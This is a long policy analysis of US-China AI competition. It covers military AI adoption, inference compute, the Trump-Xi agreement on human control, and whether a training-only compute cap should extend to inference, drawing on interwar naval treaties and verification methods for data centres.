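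Use of GenAI.mil was light in its first months. CDO Magazine's *Pentagon Expands GenAI.mil as AI Adoption Accelerates Across Military Operations* (2026) reports 1.3 million users and over 57 million prompts by late May. That is about 44 prompts per user in 23 weeks, or roughly two a week, though people who joined early or used it regularly must have sent more. In June, *The Pentagon's AI platform went from 80,000 users to 1.5 million* (Constantin, 2026) described the 1.5 million as daily users. This seems unlikely, because 1.5 million people sending one prompt a day would match the earlier total of 57 million in 38 days.

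A rough calculation suggests that this takes few chips. Suppose each prompt led the model to write 10,000 tokens, a high estimate for a memo, and an H100 wrote 500 tokens per second, as in the earlier example.

- Tokens written: 57 million × 10,000 = 5.7 × 10¹¹.
- Chip time: 5.7 × 10¹¹ ÷ 500 = 1.14 × 10⁹ seconds.
- Chips needed over 23 weeks (1.4 × 10⁷ seconds): about 80 H100s.

If peak demand was ten times the average, 800 H100s would have been enough. Both countries have millions, so having the larger fleet gives almost no advantage for office work at this intensity. Heavy use of agents could change this. Edwards reports that GenAI.mil already supports more than 100,000 custom agents, but doesn't report how often people run them.

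Most of the benefits reported so far are administrative. BGR found that users praised the platform for memos, slides and award paperwork, while some doubted it could do much else. Fortune (2026) reports that Congress required about 1,400 reports from the Pentagon in 2020, and that a Pentagon official named Michael says AI has greatly reduced the time it takes to write such reports. That could save a lot of staff time, but it is an official's account and not an independent measurement.

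Civilian agencies are harder to assess. *Buy versus Build an LLM* (2026) notes that governments disclose purchases of language models less often than models they build, so there are probably more contracts than the public knows about. GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, has analysed the challenges that 12 federal agencies reported with generative AI. The Department of War Office of Inspector General opened a new review on 29 June, but its notice, *Follow-up Evaluation on Artificial Intelligence Recommendations* (2026), gives no findings.

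### Which military uses need a large fleet

Less is public about how the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces, uses language models. ChinAI mentions reports that the PLA was an early user of DeepSeek. *Development and Deployment of DeepSeek‐Based Applications in Healthcare* lists the PLA General Hospital, which uses Huawei's Ascend chips, among those running DeepSeek's R1 model on their own premises. This is evidence that a military institution can run the model on Chinese chips, but not that soldiers use it in combat. According to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, says the PLA wants AI to help it decide and act faster than its adversaries.

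Hegseth said on 30 September that he would set up an Autonomous Warfare Command to expand the United States' use of AI and drones (Frudd, 2026, *Bessent*). A larger inference fleet wouldn't help much with many of these drones. A drone can't reach a data centre if the enemy jams its radio, so it needs a small model on its own chip. An army with a million such drones needs a million small chips and the factories to build the aircraft.

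Neither military publishes how much compute each use takes, so the last column of the table is an inference from how such systems work.

| Military use | Where the model runs | Value of a larger fleet |
|---|---|---|
| Recognising targets when the radio link may fail | On the drone | None during the mission |
| Translating at an isolated post | On a laptop or small server | Little |
| Writing memos and reports | In a data centre | Little, because it takes few chips |
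| Reading intercepted messages | In a data centre | Some, if agents investigate what they find |
| Searching software for security flaws | In a data centre | High, because agents can search different programs |
| Testing battle plans in simulation | In a data centre | High, if the simulation is realistic |

Reading a vast number of messages may take few chips. Ten million hours of phone calls a day would produce about 120 billion tokens of transcripts. An H100 at 50% utilisation can read about 2,500 tokens per second with the 100-billion-parameter model from the earlier example, so about 560 H100s could read each day's calls once within a day. An intelligence agency would need far more chips if AI agents followed up each suspicious call by searching other records and comparing the results.

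Cyber operations probably benefit most from running more copies of an AI agent, because a computer can often test which attempts work. Bessent argues that American laboratories must stay ahead because their models are the best defence against attacks using Chinese ones, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. His argument concerns model quality, which would improve more slowly under a training cap, and the number of copies searching for flaws could then matter more.

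Armed forces can't use all of a country's AI chips for secret work, because they have to keep classified data on approved networks. In a crisis, either government could take over more chips. This would ease the Chinese military's shortage but leave fewer chips for civilian users. RAND reported in 2025 that Chinese companies were already rationing compute for running models as well as training them.

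### The Trump-Xi understanding

The agreement on military AI that Trump and Xi reached on 19 November 2026 is known mainly from Bessent's television interview the next day. He gave two versions of it. In the first, people should always be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes. In the second, no "major military operation" should begin without a person involved. Only the first clearly covers a drone choosing a single target.

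VOA reports that no written statement released after the talks included the agreement. The Czech site Centrum.cz reports in *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* that the Chinese foreign ministry's account calls for keeping AI under human control but doesn't mention limits on military systems. Neither government has explained how the agreement will work, according to the headline of Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026). Neither has published a means of enforcing it.

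The agreement restricts how armed forces may deploy AI. It doesn't limit training or the amount of inference, but it could still reduce the value of a larger fleet, depending on what counts as human involvement. Centrum.cz asks whether a commander would have to confirm each strike or could approve a whole operation at once. Suppose an officer needs six minutes to review a target that AI has proposed:

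- 1,000 targets a day would take 100 hours, or about 13 officers on eight-hour shifts.
- 10,000 targets a day would take 1,000 hours, or 125 officers.

If each target needed separate approval, a military with ten times the chips would need ten times the reviewers to use them all for choosing targets. It would need no more reviewers if one approval covered the whole operation. Even separate approval might be a weak check in practice. Liao warns that without clear limits, commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on the machine's recommendations. Outside inspectors would also find it much harder to check how carefully an officer had read a recommendation than to find a data centre.

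The United States has no new law that settles how its forces may use AI. Frudd reports that Senator Mark Kelly introduced two bills in June to preserve human accountability and judgement in military uses of AI, but Congress hasn't passed either.

### Whether either state is ahead

Published evidence of staff using AI is stronger for the United States, because the Pentagon reports how many people use GenAI.mil in a week. Chinese counts mostly cover institutions that have installed a model. Those institutions may have many active users, as the survey of critical care doctors suggests, but the counts don't show how many. China could be ahead in local public services, where no comparable American count is available.

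Neither China nor the United States has shown that it gains more from AI than the other. CAICT reports that an all-in-one machine in Heilongjiang cut the time for comparing government data from five hours to under 30 seconds, and the Pentagon official also describes faster reports to Congress. Both claims come from people with a stake in the programmes. No public results from either country show which military uses AI better in combat.

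## Capacity or adoption: which country a training-only cap would favour

The United States has several times as much compute as China, but neither country has a secure lead in how widely people use AI. Which country a training-only cap favoured would depend on whether chips or good uses for them were scarcer in each. Most arguments about this are about who is ahead now, or what would happen if the United States slowed down alone, so they need some adjustment before they apply to a treaty that binds both countries.

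### The case that China would gain

Qian summarises and rejects a common argument in Washington that a slowdown would remove America's advantage in AI but not China's. According to this argument, America has the best models, while China is better at something else, usually using AI in industry and government. The argument assumes that America's lead is mainly in its best models, that a slowdown would erase that lead, and that China really is better at using AI.

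Amodei (2026) accepts part of this in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. In a passage that Qian quotes, he warns that if democracies slow down by more than their lead, Chinese projects that haven't slowed will overtake them. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American think tank, likewise argues that China gains if it tries to speed up while everyone else slows down. An enforced treaty would prevent this in training, because both countries would have to stop at the same limit. But China could still speed up its chipmaking and use of AI.

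In *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* (Astral Codex Ten, November 2025), the blogger Scott Alexander divides the contest into compute, models and applications. He argues that America is far ahead in compute and therefore in models, but that China is most likely to dominate applications, especially those that involve hardware. China already outdoes America in most advanced manufacturing, and its government can override worries about jobs or intellectual property. He thinks China plans to stay one or two years behind in models and put them to work sooner. In his example, an American GPT-7 answers questions in a data centre while a Chinese GPT-6 helps to run schools, factories and drones.

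Alexander estimates that the safety laws under discussion in late 2025 would add 1% to 2% to the cost of training, which would reduce a tenfold American lead to about 9.8-fold. He doesn't conclude that America should avoid safety rules. His estimate doesn't apply to a training-only cap, which is a far larger restriction, but his division of the contest into compute, models and applications still does. Such a cap would hold back models without restricting compute or applications. He considers America stronger in compute and China stronger in applications.

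Choyleva describes China as betting on the most widely deployed model rather than the smartest. If a capable model is cheap and open enough, firms can build it into logistics, factory systems and thousands of mundane business processes. That takes a large, dependable supply of adequate chips, not the best ones. But she also thinks that frontier progress and diffusion reinforce each other, and a cap would weaken this effect in both countries. She adds that America is pursuing diffusion too, with Microsoft, Google, Amazon and Nvidia all trying to spread AI through the economy.

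China's emphasis on AI applications also doesn't prove that it is good at them. In written testimony to a House committee on China, Kyle Chan attributed the country's focus on efficiency, adoption and physical machines partly to a shortage of compute and capital. A training-only cap wouldn't end that shortage.

### Compute as a workforce

Heim reaches the opposite conclusion in his commentary for RAND, where he compares compute to factory equipment. A company with one factory can still make a flagship product, but a company with ten can make far more of it, try out new products and spread its fixed costs over a larger output. In the same way, China can train a few excellent models without having enough chips to run them for everyone who wants them.

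Heim also describes AI systems as virtual employees whose number depends directly on compute. He therefore expects the United States, with roughly ten times as much compute as China, to deploy about ten times as many. The commentary's chart gives the United States 77% of compute and China 12%, a ratio of about 6.4.

This argument applies under a training-only cap because it doesn't require America to have better models. But it holds only if American organisations have enough work for all those virtual employees and can manage them. Heim writes about both deploying and integrating AI, and having more chips doesn't guarantee integration.

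CEPA's *America's AI advantage depends on competition and compute*, from another American think tank, argues that compute is the deciding factor now that Chinese and American models are close to parity. Parity alone doesn't show that compute is decisive, since adoption could equally separate two countries with similar models.

Anthropic's *2028* (2026) gives weight to both capacity and adoption. It ranks model quality first among four areas of competition, ahead of domestic adoption, global distribution and political resilience, and it calls compute essential to all four because serving customers takes chips too. But it also warns that China could make up for weaker models by integrating AI faster. In one of its two scenarios for 2028, China's models are slightly weaker than America's, but China makes better economic and military use of them.

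In that scenario, China wins through both adoption and access to American chips, which its companies buy under licence, smuggle in or rent abroad. Anthropic therefore recommends tighter controls, and cites a study that puts the American advantage in compute at about 11 to one if Washington adopts them. Anthropic has a commercial stake in this, because it competes with Chinese laboratories and needs more chips than it has. But its figure for Huawei, 4% of Nvidia's computing power in 2026, agrees with Epoch AI's estimate that Nvidia's output is 25 times as large.

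### Doubts about China's lead in applications

Qian thinks many accounts of China's advantages mistake resources for useful capabilities or treat a few examples as representative. Electricity is an example of the first mistake, because China generates about twice as much as the United States but lacks the chips to turn the extra power into compute.

Her evidence on talent is less relevant here. Of 100 Chinese-origin AI researchers who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 still did in 2025. Keeping these researchers helps American laboratories build frontier models, but if Ding is right, diffusion depends more on large numbers of ordinary engineers.

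Official adoption figures call for similar caution. Xinhua's *China's AI evolving fast from pilot to application* (2026) reports that AI's "penetration rate" in China's key industries has exceeded 80%, according to the government's planning agency. The article doesn't define the rate or list the industries. If the AI Plus target of 70% by 2027 uses the same measure, China has met it a year early, which would suggest that the target isn't very demanding.

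The Carnegie Endowment (2025) advises American policymakers to mostly ignore such rhetoric and look at what China can achieve in practice. It also notes that Beijing is following a method it believes worked in Internet Plus, an earlier campaign to digitise traditional industries. However, the best available comparison of users doesn't favour China. China Innovation Watch compares the official Chinese figure, about 43% of people of all ages, with a Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis survey that found 54.6% of working-age Americans using generative AI. The gap is probably smaller among people of working age.

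It is also doubtful that a slowdown would erase America's lead in models. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* considers a US slowdown without an agreement. American laboratories have about 16 times the compute of Chinese ones, which should put them about 13 months ahead, but the actual gap is six or seven months. The article attributes the difference to Chinese laboratories distilling American models, adopting methods that have already worked, and buying training data more cheaply once it is no longer new. If American laboratories slowed down, Chinese ones would have less to copy.

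Each further step in ability also takes a multiple of the compute, so America could give up much of its compute and lose relatively little ground. A factor of 16 is four doublings, and if those are worth 13 months, each is worth a little over three, so American laboratories would lose about three months of their lead if they halved their compute. ChinaTalk concludes that the United States would lose part of its lead but probably not all of it. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* also considers a purely American slowdown valuable despite competition from China. America should lose less under a treaty that held both countries to one limit than under either kind of slowdown on its own.

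### A model of capacity and absorption

A simple illustrative model, with invented numbers, helps to separate these claims. Suppose the amount of useful AI work a country does is the smaller of its capacity and its absorption. Capacity is how much AI its chips can run, and absorption is how much AI its people and organisations can put to good use. Country A has more chips, while country B is better at using AI.

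| Situation | A's capacity | A's absorption | A's useful work | B's capacity | B's absorption | B's useful work |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 10 | 4 | 4 | 2 | 6 | 2 |
| Inference becomes ten times cheaper | 100 | 4 | 4 | 20 | 6 | 6 |
| Agents then raise absorption tenfold | 100 | 40 | 40 | 20 | 60 | 20 |

At the start, more than half of A's capacity is idle because its organisations can't use it, but A still does twice as much work as B. When inference comes to need only a tenth as much compute, A gains nothing because it already had spare chips, and B overtakes it. Agents then take over much of the work of adapting workplaces to AI, which raises absorption in both countries. B runs short of chips again, and A regains the lead.

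A can always run more than B in this model, so B does more work only when A has too few uses for its chips, that is, when A's absorption is lower than both B's capacity and B's absorption. Alexander's example of the idle GPT-7 assumes that America has this shortage of uses. Heim's argument requires American absorption to be high enough that the shortage never happens.

In the model, the ratio of A's chips to B's can also mislead, because while A has more chips than it can use, adding more changes nothing. Whether B overtakes A then depends partly on B's chips but not on A's.

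Real countries have more options than A and B do. The United States could use spare capacity to produce better answers or sell it to foreign customers. China can also do some AI work without data centres. Asia Society notes that the leading open models are usually small enough to run on modest office systems, and the smaller ones on laptops and phones. *Two Loops*, a commission's paper quoted by longform.social, argues that as such models need less compute, China can gather industrial data while depending less on cutting-edge chips. Data-centre counts therefore understate China's capacity for simple tasks, but not for demanding ones.

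The balance could also differ between sectors. China might do more with AI in factories, while the United States did more in offices. The search for software flaws might absorb almost unlimited computing power, because there are always more programs to examine, so the country with more chips would do more of it.

### How soon the lead could change

In the first row of the table, B's capacity is half of A's absorption. For B to overtake, its capacity has to double relative to A's absorption. Suppose inference becomes cheaper by a factor c each year and A's absorption grows by a factor a. The time needed is then:

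years = log 2 ÷ log (c ÷ a)

The next table applies this formula, assuming that B gets no new chips and that its absorption stays above A's. A factor of three is roughly the earlier estimate for better algorithms, and 1.54 is the lower end of that estimate's confidence interval. The lower rate might be more realistic if a treaty restricts research on algorithms as well as training.

| Yearly fall in the cost of inference | Yearly growth of A's absorption | B overtakes after |
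|---|---|---|
| 3 times | none | 8 months |
| 3 times | 2 times | 1.7 years |
| 1.54 times | none | 1.6 years |
| 1.54 times | 1.3 times | 4.1 years |
| 3 times | 3 times | never |

A one-year cap would end before B caught up in most of these cases, but a five-year cap would last long enough in all but one. The starting numbers are arbitrary, so the exact times mean little, but the result in this comparison depends heavily on whether American absorption keeps up with falling costs.

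Domestic law also affects adoption. Alexander contrasts rules for AI developers with Colorado's AI Act of 2024, which he says requires any institution that uses AI in decisions to assess it for discrimination every year and let people appeal. He expects such requirements to discourage small businesses and non-profits from using AI at all. If a cap left the United States with more capacity than it could use, rules for schools and hospitals could affect the balance with China more than rules for AI developers.

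Chip controls matter because extra chips raise B's capacity, just as more efficient inference does. In the last row of the first table, B has a fifth of A's capacity and does half as much work. If B had half of A's capacity, it could run 50 units, more than A's 40. At the 11-to-one ratio in the study Anthropic cites, B could run only about nine.

A two-to-one ratio has some basis in 2025 IFP projections, cited by Alexander, of how much compute each country would add in 2026. The United States would add 31 times as much as China if nobody smuggled chips, and ten times as much if smuggling continued at its usual rate. If the US government approved a chip sale then under discussion, the ratio would fall to about two. These figures cover one year's additions, so the ratio of total stocks would approach two to one only after several years of such sales.

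American policy doesn't yet set a ratio. AI Frontiers' *The Right Way to Sell Chips to China* describes a reported plan to sell chips about 18 months behind the best. The chips offered to China would then improve as Nvidia's did, and they could still be better than any China made. Nvidia's H200 has about 32% more processing power than Huawei's 910C and 50% more memory bandwidth. ChinaTalk's *Ban the H20* calls for controls that specifically restrict inference, because China's scattered computing centres are a handicap in training but can be useful for running models. Choyleva doubts that controls can stop diffusion, since it depends on many more kinds of equipment than frontier training does.

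### Where the cap is set

The level of the cap would determine how long America kept its lead in models. If the cap were below today's frontier, as MIRI's is, both countries would rely on stronger models trained before it took effect, and America would keep its lead until models trained under the cap could match them. In the earlier example, that took more than four years.

Estimates of the lead depend on which date is used for each model. ChinaTalk reports Epoch AI's figure of about seven months, based on public releases, but adds two months because American laboratories often wait longer than Chinese ones to release their best models.

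A better model could outweigh a shortage of uses. In the second row of the first table, A does four units of work and B does six. If A's model made each unit worth more than 1.5 times as much as a unit of B's, A would get more total value. A lead of seven to nine months would probably add little value in sorting invoices, but it could be decisive in cyber operations if only the stronger model could find a certain kind of flaw.

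China could still remove that lead by stealing the model. Running a stolen model takes no training, so it wouldn't breach a training-only cap, and ChinaTalk lists theft of model parameters among the ways Chinese laboratories can benefit from American work. A low cap would make theft more tempting by closing off the legal way to catch up.

If the cap were set above today's frontier, American laboratories would probably reach it first, and Chinese ones could follow. If the present gap is a guide, the Chinese laboratories would arrive six or seven months later if they could draw on American models, and 13 or 14 months later if they could not. Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* notes that distillation can improve a model only to a limited extent, but it also credits Chinese laboratories with innovations of their own.

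China has enough chips for a training run of 10²⁷ FLOP if it concentrates them. AI Futures Project points out that a laboratory's success depends on the compute in a single project, and both countries divide their chips among many companies. If one Chinese project had 400,000 H100-equivalents, about a tenth of the chips in China, and ran them at 40% utilisation, it could finish the run in about ten weeks. Both countries would then have models trained with the same compute, so any remaining difference in quality would come from algorithms and data.

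A lower cap would therefore preserve America's lead in models for longer, if the treaty let old models keep running. That longer lead would also make the cap harder for Beijing to accept. Trivium China Podcast's *China Isn't Ignoring AI risk. It's rejecting America's Version of It* reports that Beijing rejected Amodei's call for pacing. Kendra Schaefer, an analyst at Trivium, says that China takes AI risk seriously but won't accept the premise that its own progress is the problem. China could raise the same objection to a cap that froze it several months behind. A cap above the frontier would let China catch up but would also permit more dangerous models.

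### The first years and the later ones

Neither country currently looks like A, which has chips it can't use. Moonshot had to turn subscribers away, and Anthropic rents chips from a competitor. As long as both countries are short of chips, capacity determines how much AI work each can do, and the United States can do several times as much as China. A cap would probably ease the American shortage first, because it would free more chips there. If the United States then ran out of good uses for AI, adoption would start to matter more.

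Even then, China would overtake the United States only if it could put more AI to use, and there is little evidence that it could. American firms have more of the software and digital records that make AI easy to use. Chinese public bodies bought machines that often did little, and Ding finds that China is short of skilled engineers. Transformer's *How China's AI diffusion plan could backfire* says that successful diffusion could ease some of China's structural problems, such as its ageing population, but warns that the plan may be less effective than the Party imagines. Factories are the most likely exception, though many of their machines would gain little from a larger inference fleet.

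Present evidence therefore suggests that a cap would favour the United States in its first years, and more strongly if the cap is low and chip controls continue. The US government tightened those controls in November by restricting remote access, but it is also considering allowing H200 exports, which could undo much of the effect.

Over a decade, chipmaking could matter more than adoption. Alexander points out that a treaty stopping both countries from building AI would still let China develop its chips, so China would be in a stronger position when the treaty ended than when it began. He doesn't expect China to compete seriously on compute until about 2035, but after that he expects its factories, energy supply and lower prices to give it a large advantage. He puts Nvidia's profit margin at 90%, so a Chinese company selling an equally good chip at cost could charge a tenth as much.

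A forecast that far ahead is very uncertain, but China is working on the equipment it would need. According to Choyleva, a state-backed company in Shanghai reportedly began producing China's first immersion deep-ultraviolet lithography machines, which print circuits onto chips, in late July. They are a generation behind the most advanced machines, made by the Dutch company ASML, and have not yet been shown to be precise and reliable enough for commercial production.

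Alexander suggests that a fair treaty would have to wait five to ten years for China to finish developing its chips, restrict that development, or compensate the United States in some other way. The MIRI draft and the proposal by Al Ramiah and colleagues would both impose such a restriction by capping chip production. Without one, a ten-year training cap could end with China ahead in compute as well as manufacturing.

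## Extending the cap from training to inference

If a training-only cap pushed the United States and China to compete through inference, they might later want to limit inference too. Naval powers faced a similar choice between the world wars, after a treaty had capped their battleship fleets but not their cruiser fleets.

### From battleships to cruisers

The United States, the British Empire, Japan, France and Italy signed the Washington Naval Treaty in February 1922. The treaty capped each country's total tonnage of battleships and aircraft carriers (UK Treaty Series, *Treaty for the Limitation of Naval Armament*, 1924). It limited each cruiser to 10,000 tons and eight-inch guns, but it did not limit how many cruisers a country could build. *Peace and Disarmament* (Fanning, 1995) traces this gap to a dispute over submarines. France insisted on 90,000 tons of them, and Britain then felt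 unable to limit the cruisers and destroyers it needed to defend against them.

Navies soon began building cruisers of the largest permitted size. *On the General Board of the Navy, Admiral Hilary Jones* (Braisted, 1991) gives the numbers for 1927. The London Naval Treaty set limits on cruisers in 1930 (reproduced in NavWeaps' *International Treaty for the Limitation and Reduction of Naval Armament*). In the table, heavy cruisers are those with eight-inch guns.

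| | United States | Britain | Japan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battleship limit, 1922 | 525,000 tons | 525,000 tons | 315,000 tons |
| Limit on total cruisers, 1922 | none | none | none |
| Heavy cruisers authorised, building or planned, 1927 | 8 | 13 | 8 |
| Heavy cruiser limit, 1930 | 18 | 15 | 12 |
| Limit on all cruisers, 1930 | 323,500 tons | 339,000 tons | 208,850 tons |

The three countries had tried and failed to limit cruisers at Geneva in 1927. Britain wanted at least 70 to protect its shipping routes, while the United States wanted fewer and larger ones. By early 1929 the American programme had grown from eight heavy cruisers to 23. The London treaty cut it to 18, and Britain dropped three it had planned, according to Papers Past's *First Lord Explains*.

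Fanning notes that American officers already wanted 10,000-ton cruisers before the Washington conference, so the treaty didn't cause all of this building. But the ten-year halt in battleship construction made cruisers more important, and they became the main dispute in naval arms control. After 1930 the navies turned to light cruisers, which had smaller guns but were about as big and powerful as heavy ones, according to a post on a forum run by the IET, an engineering institution. Japan walked out of the next talks in January 1936, and the U.S. Naval Institute dates a new naval race from then.

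Compute could shift faster than shipbuilding did, because an owner can switch many chips from training to inference without building anything. The owner could also switch them back, whereas a cruiser could never become a battleship. Ships of 10,000 tons are hard to hide, so governments could rely largely on each other's reports. All three naval powers also wanted to spend less on warships, but inference earns money, so governments have much less reason to limit it.

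The naval talks also faced a measurement problem that an inference cap would share. To compare large cruisers with small ones, American officials devised a "yardstick" that combined tonnage, age and guns. Admiral Hilary Jones, the US Navy's expert on arms limits, counted a six-inch gun as 0.96 of an eight-inch gun because it fired faster. He thought a cruiser kept 60% of its value at the end of its life, but the General Board, the navy's advisory body of senior officers, put it at 50%. H100-equivalents are just as debatable, since Nvidia's lead over Huawei is smaller in memory bandwidth than in arithmetic. If a treaty counted only arithmetic, the US and China would both have a reason to build chips with more bandwidth, much as navies turned to light cruisers.

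### What each design would do to ordinary services

The proposals that limit or monitor computing speed set very different thresholds. The table converts each threshold to a number of H100s and estimates how many agents those chips could run, using the earlier example of ten agents per chip.

| Proposal | Level | Agents at that level | What applies above it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 16 H100s | 160 | Monitoring |
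| Miotti and colleagues | 100 H100s | 1,000 | Licence |
| Aguirre | 1,000 H100s | 10,000 | Licence |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10,000 H100s | 100,000 | Ban |
| Aguirre | 100,000 H100s | 1 million | Ban |

The two bans would restrict the size of a cluster but not a country's total compute. A company with a million H100s could keep them all by dividing them among 100 separate clusters under the limit from Miotti and colleagues, or ten under Aguirre's. This would add some cost, but Ord notes that inference is easier than training to spread over many locations. Some existing sites would be too large. Huawei's data centre at Horinger, with 81,000 H100-equivalents, would fit under Aguirre's limit but is eight times the limit from Miotti and colleagues.

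The speed limits would mainly act as a second barrier to large training runs. At 40% utilisation, a cluster of 10,000 H100s would need almost eight years to perform 10²⁷ FLOP, and one of 100,000 would need more than nine months.

The licence requirements would affect many more businesses. At the price MIRI gives, 100 H100s cost about $3 million, which many universities and small cloud companies could afford. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate that 10,000 to 30,000 data centres worldwide draw enough power to run 100 H100s, though most hold ordinary computers. Licensed companies could keep serving customers, but the delay and paperwork would burden small companies most.

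MIRI's threshold of 16 H100s covers even more hardware, but it only triggers monitoring. A Chinese hospital could run DeepSeek-R1 at one byte per parameter on about nine H100s without being monitored. If it bought a second machine of the same size, it would have to accept monitoring or move its chips to a monitored data centre. Moving them might conflict with its policy of keeping patient records on its premises.

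Limits on particular uses would not affect most customers. Amodei's waiting period, for example, would stop a new model from helping to build its successor but not from answering customers' questions. Ord suggests applying stricter rules to models above 10²⁶ FLOP of pre-training, and also to smaller ones, perhaps above 10²⁴, if developers have post-trained them to use a lot of inference. He acknowledges that this would make the threshold less clear, and that clarity is its main merit.

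Enforcing rules on use requires knowing what a model is doing. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, say that monitoring every copy of a model is difficult. They suggest using strong security to keep the parameters inside one data centre and monitoring that data centre closely. This can't work for open-weight models, because anyone can copy them. They also suggest training models to refuse to help break an agreement. They think this is probably feasible for current models after a few years of research but may be extremely hard for more capable ones.

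None of the four proposals that name thresholds sets a national total for inference like the tonnage totals in the naval treaties. Two of them come closest because they cap chip production, which would slow the growth of chip fleets without switching off any chips.

### A reserve for training

Limiting inference could also make a training cap safer if the treaty collapsed. Koopmanschap and Barten start from the principle that any capacity large enough to break an agreement must be controlled, and a large inference fleet is large enough to do so, whatever its owner uses it for today.

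Suppose the treaty ended and each government gathered a tenth of its country's chips for one training run of 10²⁸ FLOP, ten times the loosest proposed limit. At 40% utilisation:

- The United States, with 2.9 million H100-equivalents, would finish in about 100 days.
- China, with 400,000, would need about two years.

A cap on training alone would let both fleets keep growing. If they doubled every nine months, as sales of new AI compute have done, they would be 16 times as large after three years. The United States could then finish the same run in about six days and China in about six weeks. Either government could be well into the run before the other had decided how to respond.

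These figures assume the chips are suitable for frontier training. Much of China's compute isn't, and a fleet built only for inference could be scattered over sites with slow connections. But Scher and Thiergart expect better methods of distributed training to let many data centres work together, which would make scattered chips more useful for training.

In the naval treaties, merchant ships were the closest equivalent to this reserve. The Washington treaty banned peacetime preparations for converting them into warships, except for strengthening their decks to carry guns of up to six inches. American admirals still worried, because Britain had five times as many large merchant ships as the United States that it could convert to cruisers. Chips that could run models but not train them would be like merchant ships with decks too weak for guns. Scher and Thiergart recommend starting to develop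 such chips early, because development may take years.

A national cap on chips would make the reserve smaller. Speed limits on each cluster would make the reserve slower to use, provided that governments couldn't quickly reconnect the clusters. Monitoring would leave its size unchanged but warn the other side that a run had begun.

### Checking that a site only runs models

Scher and Thiergart propose to find the chips first, set aside sites too small for a large training run, and then check what the remaining sites are used for. Scher was also the first author of MIRI's draft treaty. They consider restricting the connections between chips one of the most promising methods. For example, inspectors could allow fast links within a group of 128 chips but only a very slow link to anything outside it. The slow link could carry text but not the huge amounts of data that chips exchange when they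 train a model together.

A rough calculation shows how large the difference is, again for a model with 100 billion parameters:

- If each of 128 H100s writes 500 tokens per second, at four bytes per token, the group sends out about 256 kilobytes per second.
- In training, groups of chips have to share corrections to all the parameters. At two bytes each, that is 200 gigabytes every time.
- A link just fast enough for the text would take about nine days to carry one set of corrections.

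A training run needs many thousands of these exchanges. Even if the link were made ten times as fast to leave room for incoming text, each exchange would take most of a day. Scher and Thiergart think that minor changes to existing technology, along with physical access and monitoring, would probably be enough. Inspectors wouldn't need to see any code, so companies could protect their trade secrets.

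The restriction would suit text services, but video would need a faster link. It could also burden China more than the United States, since a limit of 128 chips would split Huawei's largest systems, which have 8,192 chips, into 64 parts. It would constrain only large training runs. A group of 128 H100s could perform 10²³ FLOP, MIRI's limit for post-training, in about three weeks, so inspectors would need another method for smaller runs.

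Inspectors can also check the operator's records. The data centre logs everything its chips do, and inspectors re-run a sample of the work to see whether the results match. If they choose entries at random, the chance of finding at least one false entry in k checks is 1 − (1 − p)^k, where p is the share of entries that are false.

If 1% of entries were false, 300 checks would find at least one of them 95% of the time. But in the earlier example of one million H100s, a training run of 10²⁵ FLOP took only 0.08% of the year's output. If false entries made up the same share of the log, inspectors would need about 3,700 checks for the same confidence. A limit of 10²⁷ FLOP would be much easier to enforce this way, because a run of that size would take 8% of the year's output.

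Scher and Thiergart have serious doubts about these methods. Inspectors would have to re-run the work in a data centre that both governments trusted not to leak secrets, which Scher and Thiergart call "a tall order". They expect it to be hard to tell training from inference by power use alone, and better algorithms and distributed training could weaken many of the checks. Most of the methods in their report need years of development, though a secure processor attached to each AI chip to check its work might be an exception. They think engineers could design and test one version in under two years and fit it to existing chips. They remain hopeful overall because physical inspection can often replace technology that isn't ready.

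Koopmanschap and Barten, writing later, are more confident about sites that inspectors already know. They reason that a government can always switch off a site it can't verify. Of the eight proposals they compare, five include restrictions on connections and three include re-running work. But they say it is still unclear whether external checks can cover every chip without built-in security, and they don't examine how the United States and China would each verify the other's enforcement.

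A site that provably only runs models could still contribute to training, because reinforcement learning consists largely of inference and the site could produce practice attempts for training elsewhere.

### Would governments accept it?

An inference cap would have an economic cost, though perhaps a smaller one than it seems. If both countries froze their chip fleets at today's size, better algorithms would still let the same chips do three times as much work each year, by the earlier estimate. Without the freeze, growth in chips would raise that to about 7.5 times. The freeze would slow the growth of AI services without stopping it, unless the treaty also restricted research on algorithms. Because algorithms improve, a cap on chips or FLOP would also not hold AI work at a fixed level for long.

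Some limits would also need more intrusive inspection than others. A training-only cap already requires inspectors at large sites, so counting the chips there would add little intrusion. Limits on use would be much harder to accept, because inspectors or their software might have to examine what companies, hospitals and government agencies ask their models to do.

Each government would also give up something it values. An equal limit at China's current level would require the United States to switch off about 25 million of its 29 million H100-equivalents. A limit that preserved the current seven-to-one ratio would give China 14% of the American allowance. Japan left the naval treaty system even though it had 60% of the American allowance for battleships and about 65% for cruisers. China would also have to limit the inference it needs for its AI Plus plan.

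The United States might fear that an inference cap would make China's other strengths more important. In 1925 the U.S. Navy's General Board opposed extending the naval limits to cruisers for a similar reason, because Britain's merchant ships and overseas bases would have counted for more once both countries had the same number of warships. If a treaty limited both training and inference, adoption of AI would matter more, as would robots and other machines that run small models on their own chips. American officials who believe China is better at applying AI could object on these grounds.

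These difficulties are the best argument for limiting only training at first. Companies could keep selling the models they have, patients and workers could keep using them, and the two governments would not have to agree on how much inference each deserved. Naval arms control offers some support for this approach. The five powers signed the Washington treaty with their dispute over cruisers and submarines unresolved, but when three of them later tried to settle the cruiser question at Geneva, the talks collapsed.

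Waiting would also probably make limits on inference harder to introduce. By the time of the London conference, the United States had authorised 23 heavy cruisers, and its admirals fought even small cuts. In September 1929, President Hoover's officials spent a day pressing the General Board, which still refused to go below 21. Companies and ministries that had spent years building their work around AI would probably resist limits on inference at least as strongly.

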